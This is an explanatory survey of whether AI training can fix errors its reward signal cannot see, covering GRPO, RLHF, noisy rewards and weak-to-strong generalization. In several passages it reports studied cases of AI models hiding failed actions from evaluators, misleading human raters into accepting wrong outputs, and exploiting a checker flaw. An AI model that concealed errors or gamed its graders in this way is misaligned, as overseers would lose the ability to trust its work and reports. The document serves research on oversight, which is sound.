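# Improvement from training signals that never identify the error being fixed

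## The argument that unseen errors cannot be corrected

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers improve it using training signals, such as a program's score, a human reader's preference, a label, or a demonstration. A training signal is whatever determines how the training procedure changes the model. A common argument in work on AI oversight holds that training cannot remove an error that its signal fails to reveal. For example, a grader of mathematical proofs might catch gross blunders but be unable to tell a subtly wrong proof from a right one, and so give both the same score. It is hard to see how a model trained on those scores could come to produce more right proofs and fewer subtly wrong ones.

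The subtle flaw is an unseen error because the training signal does not mark it as an error on the outputs where it occurs. Developers have some reason to expect more such errors. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that assistants now read web pages and run software out of the user's sight, while the user still supplies the thumbs up or down, and that checking all of a model's work takes longer as the tasks grow. If the argument holds without exception, training can correct only the errors that the grader can see. Several experiments appear to be counterexamples, but whether they are depends on exactly what the argument assumes.

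### From a reward to a changed model

A language model answers a prompt by drawing one token at a time (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning the model generates a response, known as a rollout; a grader, human or automatic, assigns it a number, the reward; and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that well-paid responses become more likely. The basic rule for doing so is the policy gradient, "policy" being the name for the model considered as a source of choices:

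change in parameters = η × average over rollouts of [ reward × ∇ log π(response | prompt) ]

Here π(response | prompt) is the probability that the model gives that response, ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest, and η is the step size. A reward of 1 applies the full update, and a reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others.

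In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements and then scores the rollouts in their place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives a reward of 1 or 0 after comparing the final answer with a reference or running generated code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after the initial stage, introduced RLVR under that name. Checking answers this way only partly solves the problem of graders missing errors. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer that the model reached through flawed steps is a false positive, and it still receives the full reward.

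Most open reasoning models now learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained an extra network to estimate how much reward a prompt usually yields. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Each rollout then gets an advantage,

A = (r − m) / s

where r is its own reward, m the mean reward of the group and s the group's standard deviation. The advantage takes the place of the raw reward in the update. Suppose that the model writes four proofs of one theorem, of which one is right, one is subtly wrong and two are plainly wrong. A perfect grader pays 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the right proof gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The grader with poor eyesight pays 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives a mean and a standard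 deviation of 0.5 each.

| Rollout | Perfect grader: reward | Advantage | Poor grader: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right proof | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Subtly wrong proof | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Plainly wrong proof | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Plainly wrong proof | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

With the poor grader, the update reinforces the subtly wrong proof as strongly as the right one. If all four proofs look right to the grader, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker is correct.

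### The argument in its strongest form

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised update in which the new probability of a choice is proportional to the old probability times exp(ηA), where A is the choice's advantage. For whole responses, one step multiplies the ratio of right proofs to subtly wrong proofs by exp(η(A_right − A_wrong)). When the grader gives both the same reward, the two advantages are equal on average, so the exponent is zero and the ratio does not change, even after a million steps. A larger model, a better optimiser or more data of the same kind does not help.

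In an example with invented numbers, a model begins with 10% correct proofs, 30% subtly wrong ones and 60% plain blunders. Training removes only the blunders, because the grader can't see the subtle errors. The correct and subtly wrong proofs stay in a ratio of one to three, so accuracy rises from 10% to 25% and then stops rising. The grader's approval rate goes from 40% to 100%. She accepted a third of the wrong proofs before training and accepts all of them afterwards, although her ability to spot errors has not changed.

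Real graders also make haphazard mistakes, and the argument covers these if one states it for averages. Let p be the probability of a correct response to a given prompt. For a small step of the same idealised kind, with the advantage taken simply as reward minus mean,

change in p ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (average reward when correct − average reward when wrong)

If the reward is independent of correctness given the prompt, the last bracket is zero and the expected update contains no term that favours the correct output. Gupta and Joshi write the same quantity as one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. It is zero for a grader who accepts every proof (rates of 1 and 0) and for one who tosses a coin (½ and ½). The theory in their survey predicts that at this point the model drifts aimlessly without learning, and experiments on code generation confirm this. Chen and colleagues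 prove that when the reward in GRPO is purely random, the advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero for any group size, so its mean is exactly zero.

This strongest version of the argument is about the average result of training, since any single run could turn out better or worse by luck. It allows that training may improve everything the grader can detect.

### What the evaluator cannot observe

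The proof grader sees the whole proof but doesn't understand it. Evaluators often see only part of the work. Lang and colleagues study an assistant that installs software, such as the CUDA toolkit for a graphics card, while the evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log then contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. An evaluator who rarely suspects concealment prefers a log that doesn't mention CUDA to one that shows an error, and training on her preferences produces an assistant that hides errors.

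Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that RLHF ignores the difference between the two. Suppose also that the policy that is best by the resulting feedback is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy is not best by the feedback. Then the trained policy must show at least one of two faults compared with the optimal one. It may inflate its apparent performance by increasing the evaluator's overestimates, or it may "overjustify", giving up real value to make a good impression.

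One might hope to repair this by modelling the evaluator. Their further theorem grants the designer precise knowledge of what the evaluator believes after each observation, together with an unlimited supply of comparisons, and asks what the feedback then determines. Write G(s) for the true value of a sequence of events s, and B(s | o) for the evaluator's belief that s happened, given that she observed o. The value that she sees in an observation is the belief-weighted average

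V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

and she prefers observation a to observation b with probability σ(β(V(a) − V(b))), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently she follows her own estimate. If she observes everything, V is G, and her comparisons fix G up to an added constant, which has no effect on what is best to do. If she does not, her choices depend on G only through those averages. Add to G any function that averages to zero under her belief after every possible observation, and every comparison comes out as before. The feedback therefore determines G only up to such functions, restricted to those that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. Lang and colleagues call this remainder the ambiguity.

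In the CUDA example, the feedback leaves the true values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, values of 1 and 1 fit her feedback, and so do values of 5 for success with suppression and −3 for success without it. A system that learns the second pair has an incentive to suppress errors, even though its model of the evaluator is perfect. In a companion example about installing the NumPy library, the feedback determines the true values even though the evaluator still sees only part of what happens, because no assignment of rewards to states could produce the other values that would fit it. Partial observation therefore may leave the true values undetermined, but it doesn't have to. In a small simulation of the two examples under four settings, ordinary RLHF missed the optimal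 policy every time, while a version with the evaluator's beliefs built in found it in three, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

The theorem supports the argument more strongly than the proof grader does, because it does not depend on any weakness in the learning method. However, it shows only that *without further assumptions or inductive biases*, no algorithm can pick out the true values among those that fit the feedback. A large pretrained model has many inductive biases.

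### The experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known empirical case for the argument. Wen and colleagues gave two tasks to models with seven billion parameters. In the QuALITY task, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In the APPS task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. For QuALITY, the reward came from either a task-specific reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments or a general one that learned from the preferences of visitors to the ChatBot Arena website. For APPS, Wen and colleagues first observed that people checking code mostly try a few simple inputs, so they gave a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests.

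They then hired people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on inputs of their own. None of them knew which model had produced what. Correctness barely moved. The human verdicts did:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
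|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column counts only questions that both models got wrong, so a shift towards harder or easier mistakes cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, and still passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less. The results follow the same pattern as the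 invented example above, but with real people as graders.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reward models for the passage task never received the passage. The model in training received only the opening, which in some 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. They reran the experiment that used the general reward model, giving the full text to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model that could fit the text (Llama 3.1) and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in their main account (36% to 70% in their appendix), and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern also disappeared when they withheld the missing text again but kept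 the other changes, though accuracy then stayed near chance, so part of the original effect came from the older model or the prompts. They did not repeat the human study, rerun the other reward model, or dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They wrote that the gaps in the reward model were deliberate and represented a human judge without time to look things up in a long text, and that nobody had prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for doing so. That may be true, but the original paper presents its setup as a standard pipeline, and readers could not tell from it that the passage was missing.

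This considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models deceptive. It weakens the argument about unseen errors much less, and in one respect supports it. A reward model without the passage is close to the ideal blind grader, because it can reward tone and apparent support but can hardly reward truth. Accuracy did not improve while that reward model supplied the training signal, and it rose when the missing information was restored. However, the trained model also lacked the passage, and even a perfectly accurate reward could not have taught it answers that its input did not contain. The passage task therefore cannot show that the blind signal held accuracy down. The programming task is better evidence, since about two thirds of its problem descriptions fitted in full into the model's input, but Chandna and colleagues ran only minor checks on it.

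A later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), used different measures and also showed that approval can rise while something the evaluator fails to penalise gets worse. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a large gain over the starting model. On a marketplace benchmark, the same training increased all four of the misleading habits studied: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to mislead).

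### What the argument assumes

The derivation above depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail, so it does not prove the argument for training in general.

The argument requires the signal to be blind on average as well as case by case. A grader who accepts 70% of right proofs and 60% of subtly wrong ones is of little use on any single proof, and most people would say that she cannot tell them apart. But the bracket in the formula is then 0.1 rather than zero, and a model can learn from that difference over enough rollouts. People who make the argument often infer that the grader's rewards carry no information about the error from the fact that she cannot see it, but this does not follow.

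When the training signal consists of labels, the argument also depends on the student (the model in training) copying the errors of the supervisor that supplied the labels. If those errors follow a pattern the student can learn, a student that imitates perfectly will reproduce them. But imitation is rarely perfect, and some students end up more accurate than their supervisors.

The update must be neutral, meaning that a reward without information leaves the model's average behaviour unchanged. The plain policy gradient has this property. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues find that some algorithms keep performance flat under random rewards, but that GRPO and its predecessor PPO, which modify the plain gradient in several ways, can raise or lower it considerably.

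The argument also holds only if the model adds no information of its own. In the proof grader example, the grader's rewards are the only source of new information. But a pretrained model already contains a lot of mathematics, and its sampled answers to the same question can agree or disagree with each other. A procedure that rewards agreement uses information that no outside supervisor provided.

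Finally, the argument assumes that behaviours change independently. The ratio calculation handled prompts one at a time, as if the model kept a separate table of probabilities for each. But all prompts share the same parameters, so the grader's feedback on short proofs, which she can check, also changes how the model writes the long proofs that she cannot check.

When a score rises under a signal that never identified the error, the cause can be either error correction or elicitation. *Error correction* is a change after which the model gets right what it could not reliably get right before under any ordinary prompt or sampling method. For example, a child who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators will answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3, however the question is worded. If she answers 5/6 a month later, and gets similar sums right too, she has learned something. *Elicitation*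 is a change that makes the model more likely to use an ability it already had. A pupil who can do long division but guesses to finish early will get better marks when his teacher requires written working, even though he has learned no new arithmetic. Random rewards have raised some models' mathematics scores, and *Spurious Rewards* attributes this gain to elicitation, arguing that the training amplified a habit the models had already acquired.

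The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because "reliably" is a matter of degree. A model that finds the right proof once in a thousand attempts has the ability in some sense, but training that raises this to nine in ten has done more than remind it. A defender of the argument can accept any amount of elicitation and still maintain that the signal taught the model nothing about the unseen error. How much elicitation can reassure an overseer depends on the error. It cannot supply a proof that the model is unable to produce, but it may be enough if the model could have produced the right proof and gave the grader a plausible wrong one instead.

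## How random errors in a signal cancel out

The simplest counterexample to the argument about unseen errors is a supervisor whose mistakes are random. Suppose a supervisor looks at pairs of decimals, such as 0.35 and 0.4, and marks the larger one. She knows how to do this, but she is careless and clicks the wrong number 30% of the time. Nothing about an individual label shows whether it is wrong. A student that sees enough of her labels can still learn to compare decimals perfectly.

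### Labels that are wrong at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved this for tasks with two possible answers, where the student chooses from a finite list of candidate rules. Let η now stand for the chance that a label is wrong (rather than for a step size), and suppose that this chance is the same for every input. Let d be a rule's true error, meaning the share of inputs on which it gives the wrong answer. The rule disagrees with a label in two cases: when the rule is wrong and the label right, and when the rule is right and the label wrong. Adding the two gives

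disagreement with the labels = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η) × d

With η = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 34%, and a rule that guesses at random disagrees with half. The noise pulls every rule's disagreement rate towards one half, but it doesn't change the order of the rules as long as η is below ½. With enough data, the rule that best fits the noisy labels therefore also has the lowest true error.

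The cost is in the amount of data. A perfect rule and a rule with true error ε differ in their disagreement rates by (1 − 2η)ε, and the student has to detect this gap through the luck of the sample. Chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². At η = 0.3 this is 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many as the same calculation gives for clean labels. At η = 0.45 it is 100 times as many. Angluin and Laird's full bound for N candidate rules and a tolerated failure chance δ is

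examples needed = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For a million rules, a true error of at most 10% and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 3,800 examples at η = 0 and 23,900 at η = 0.3. A student who knew that every label was right would need only about 185 examples, because the student could discard each rule the first time it disagreed with a label.

The designer doesn't need to know the error rate, η, beforehand. The perfect rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η and every other rule disagrees more, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird turn this into a procedure that assumes only that fewer than half the labels are wrong.

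Most supervisors make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore let a true yes become a no with probability ρ₊ and a true no become a yes with probability ρ₋. Unequal rates mislead a naive student. If the supervisor misses 40% of the yeses and wrongly reports 10% of the noes, the rule that best matches her labels answers yes only when the real chance of a yes exceeds 80%, where it should require 50%. Natarajan and colleagues correct this by giving the two kinds of disagreement different weights, and they prove that with the right weights

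weighted disagreement = ½(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true error + a constant

The order of the rules is again correct if the two rates sum to less than one. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

### The same errors in one place

A different supervisor also gets 30% of the pairs wrong, because she believes that a decimal with more digits is larger. She puts 0.35 above 0.4, for example, but correctly compares decimals with the same number of digits. The correct rule disagrees with 30% of her labels, as it did with the careless supervisor's. But the rule "more digits means larger" disagrees with none of them, so a student that looks for the best fit will adopt it, and more data will only make the student more certain. The designer's estimate of the error rate is also wrong, because the lowest disagreement rate on the list is now zero, which suggests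 that the labels are perfect.

Whether random errors cancel out depends on the error rate within each group of inputs that the student can tell apart. Suppose the supervisor's 30% error rate comes from a 40% error rate on three quarters of the inputs. The correct answer still has a majority in every group, so the student can learn it. Now suppose the 30% comes from a 60% error rate on half of the inputs. A student that follows the majority gets that entire half wrong, so its overall error rate is 50%, worse than the supervisor's.

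Angluin and Laird give a subtler example with two inputs. One makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, and the other makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a false rule disagrees with only 47.2%, so an average error rate below half isn't enough to identify the true rule. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for label errors more generally. Hardly any errors are tolerable if an adversary places them. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide class of problems, no algorithm can guarantee a true error below the rate of malicious errors. A student can learn perfectly from labels with 30% random errors, but 5% malicious errors rule out a guarantee of 95% accuracy.

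### Votes and weak chess players

A student that learns from noisy labels in effect counts votes, because each label on a similar input is another ballot. The simplest version has three judges who are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. And if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right no more often than a single judge. This matters when the judges are language models, because Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the votes of nine leading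 models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the votes are moves in chess games. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained models with 50 million parameters on each. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training data contained only the moves and the result, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To measure each model's strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

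The result depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves with the frequencies it has learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player it imitates. It plays each player's moves as often as that player would, so its expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best of them. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most common move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the others split evenly among four different blunders. An imitator at temperature 1 plays the best move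 40% of the time, and at a temperature near 0 it plays it every time. If 40% found the best move but 45% chose the same bad capture, the low temperature would make the model blunder every time. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions, which is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they make one bad mistake.

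The vote works only if the voters err in different ways. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. They may be right, but all three results also fit a ceiling near 1500 for such a small model that cannot see the board. Later work has refined the account more than it has tested it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) separates the removal of noise, which works at low temperature "as long as errors are uncorrelated", from two other ways of surpassing one's sources: drawing on specialists who mostly keep to their own fields, and combining knowledge that no single source had put together. None of the three covers the discovery of a new skill. The vote also produced only modest strength by the standards of chess models. *CHSM8* (2026), a chess transformer whose training was not limited to weak players, beat the model with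 the 1500 cap in 163 of 200 games and lost 7.

### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, the student produces its own answers, and the noise is in the reward. Let J, which statisticians call Youden's index, be the chance that a correct answer receives the reward minus the chance that an incorrect one does. When rewards are 1 or 0, J equals the earlier bracketed term that determines whether an update favours correct answers. It also equals Natarajan and colleagues' factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which becomes 1 − 2η when both error rates are η.

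The grader who accepts 70% of right proofs and 60% of subtly wrong ones has J = 0.1. When she grades one of each, she accepts only the right one with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and only the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Otherwise she treats them alike. A hundred comparisons therefore produce, on average, 28 updates in the right direction and 18 in the wrong one. A single comparison provides very little information, but the 10 extra updates in the right direction per hundred comparisons accumulate.

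Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does with such rewards. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ. If p is the chance that the model answers a prompt correctly and there is one correct and one incorrect type of answer, then for small steps

change in p ≈ step size × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

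Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Training moves towards correct answers when J is positive and away from them when J is negative, with no average push at 0. If scores rise when J is zero or negative, the cause must lie outside this equation. Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", meaning that it slows learning but does not change where learning ends, as long as J is positive. At J = 0.5, they expect training to take roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

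They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They used a set of tests to check whether each program was correct, then randomly chose whether to reward it, with separate probabilities for correct and incorrect programs. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

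| J | Incorrect programs rewarded | Correct programs refused | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts, but several details fit less well. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that they would. At J = −0.1 the push is weak, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that responses grew too long and the software cut them off without a reward, which would have lowered J further.

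The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, and rewarding incorrect programs did more harm than refusing correct ones. Rad and colleagues' equation for the early stage of training fits this better than the late-stage result they connect it to, which predicts the opposite order, with faster progress when the checker never refuses a correct answer. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 when the checker's only error is refusing correct programs and 0.44 when its only error is accepting incorrect ones. The equation divides by σ, so the push is more than twice as strong in the first case.

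### How much noise training tolerates

Other experiments with flipped rewards show that tolerance depends heavily on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups of rollouts, the best result stayed within 2 points of a clean run, but reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips. They used a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point, and Rad and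 colleagues' theory implies that under such a penalty noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the more optimistic claims, chiefly the finding in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, an automatic judge and manual inspection removed 16.4% of the data. After training on the rest, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for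 putting an answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%.

They found the same with human mistakes. In a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, they had to correct 372. Five models were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one.

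These results are consistent with the experiments with random flips, because the errors differ in kind. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from the model itself. When the key contains a wrong answer that the model often gives, that answer earns the reward every time and the correct answer never does. J is negative for that question, and sampling more rollouts cannot average the error away. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of findings in the same way.

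Even so, errors of this kind may partly cancel across questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a growing share of correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most results stayed close to those with a clean key. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science questions, but both Qwen and Llama deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. Tolerance of 70% is possible because wrong answers to an open question vary, so many of them don't match the corrupted key. Suppose the most frequent wrong answer makes up 30% of the model's wrong responses. With 70% of the key corrupted, a correct response still earns the reward 30% of the time and an incorrect one only 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. Pooled over all questions, the difference, J, is 0.09. A model can benefit from this difference if it learns general habits of reasoning,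 but not if it memorises the answer to each question. Llama appears to have memorised answers on mathematics, where its rewards during training were nearly the same however many answers in the key were wrong.

A designer who knows the error rates can try to undo their effect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust GRPO for separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection, much as Natarajan and colleagues adjusted the weights on labels. This improved reasoning under both artificial and real checker errors. But a correction of this type did not help when Zhu and Kang tried it on wrong answers that came from the model, even though it used the true error rates, as Gupta and Joshi note.

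### Which unseen errors cancel

A single value of J can also hide the error that matters. The proof grader described earlier, who rejects only blunders, at first rewards every correct proof and a third of the incorrect ones, so J is 0.67, which looks good. Once training has removed the blunders, she accepts every proof, so J is 0 and accuracy stops rising. "Rate, not fate" fails here because it assumes that all kinds of wrong answer are equally likely to be rewarded.

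The model can also make J fall by finding a flaw in the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which an otherwise accurate checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker answered 0.6% of the arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a flaw rewarded its trigger only half the time, the model did not exploit it. An overseer therefore has to compare how often the grader accepts correct answers with how often she accepts answers containing the particular error, and repeat the comparison as the model changes.

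Where that difference is positive, random errors are a counterexample to the usual argument. The careless supervisor's student answers correctly even on pairs she mislabelled, so training has removed errors that the signal marked as correct on those examples. This is error correction, at least for a student that could not compare decimals before. The stricter version of the argument, in which right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, describes the case J = 0 and still holds. RLVR is harder to classify. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a model that never produces a correct answer to a prompt stays at p = 0 whatever the value of J. A noisy reward can make a rare success reliable, which may count as error correction, but the model must produce the right answer by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

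## Students that outperform supervisors with systematic errors

A supervisor who thinks that a decimal with more digits is larger passes this mistake on to any student that looks only for the best fit to her labels. But a pretrained model has already read a great deal of correct arithmetic, so it may learn "choose the larger number" from a few hundred labels and need many more to learn "choose the number with more digits". If training stops after the model learns the first rule but before it learns the second, it marks 0.4 as larger than 0.35, even though every label it saw for such pairs had the opposite answer.

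Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization when the student is the stronger model and becomes more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its training data.

### Small models as supervisors

The name and the standard experiment come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who introduced both in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models existed to test, so they put a small model in the place of the people:

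1. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset.
2. This model, the supervisor, labelled the other half, mistakes included.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They then asked how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered, and called the answer the performance gap recovered:

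PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, then PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1. The formula does not account for what the student could do before training. If the same model already answered 75% of the questions correctly from a plain prompt, the supervisor contributed nothing, but PGR would still be 0.5.

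Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They tested them on 22 language datasets with two possible answers (on ethics, common sense and sentiment, among other subjects), chess puzzles that asked for the best move, and the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every combination. On the language datasets, PGR was above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors, and often exceeded 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, and larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones. On human preferences, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

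Of the three tasks, the preference task is the closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on models more capable than people. In chess, training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students solve fewer puzzles than the same model did without any training on puzzles, which PGR alone would not show.

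### How students come to copy errors

With unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels should reproduce the supervisor exactly, with a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw students move in that direction. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. It could not yet have been memorising individual labels, so it must have been learning the pattern in the errors. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that point requires correct labels, which the overseers they had in mind would not have.

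The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 70%, the student must share its wrong answer on at least 10%. Larger students shared fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the mistakes of smaller models, at least from limited data.

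Their most successful remedy on language tasks was an extra term in the training loss, which they called a confidence loss:

loss = (1 − w) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + w × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the student gives more probability to the target. The student's own answer is rounded to "yes" or "no", and the loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. If the supervisor gives "yes" a 70% probability, the student leans towards "no", and w = 0.75, the target for "yes" becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the update pushes the student towards its own "no". The weight w starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so that the student can learn the task from the supervisor's labels before it begins to overrule them.

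With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. It also relied on some outside knowledge, because Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets and set the rounding so that half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes". For the largest students, w rose to 0.75, so most of the target came from the student. Much of the gain is therefore hard to attribute to the supervisor's labels.

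The confidence loss requires a task with few possible answers. For chess, Burns and colleagues instead used a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling puzzles for the next. This helped the largest students most. For the preference task, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations without the human verdicts, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

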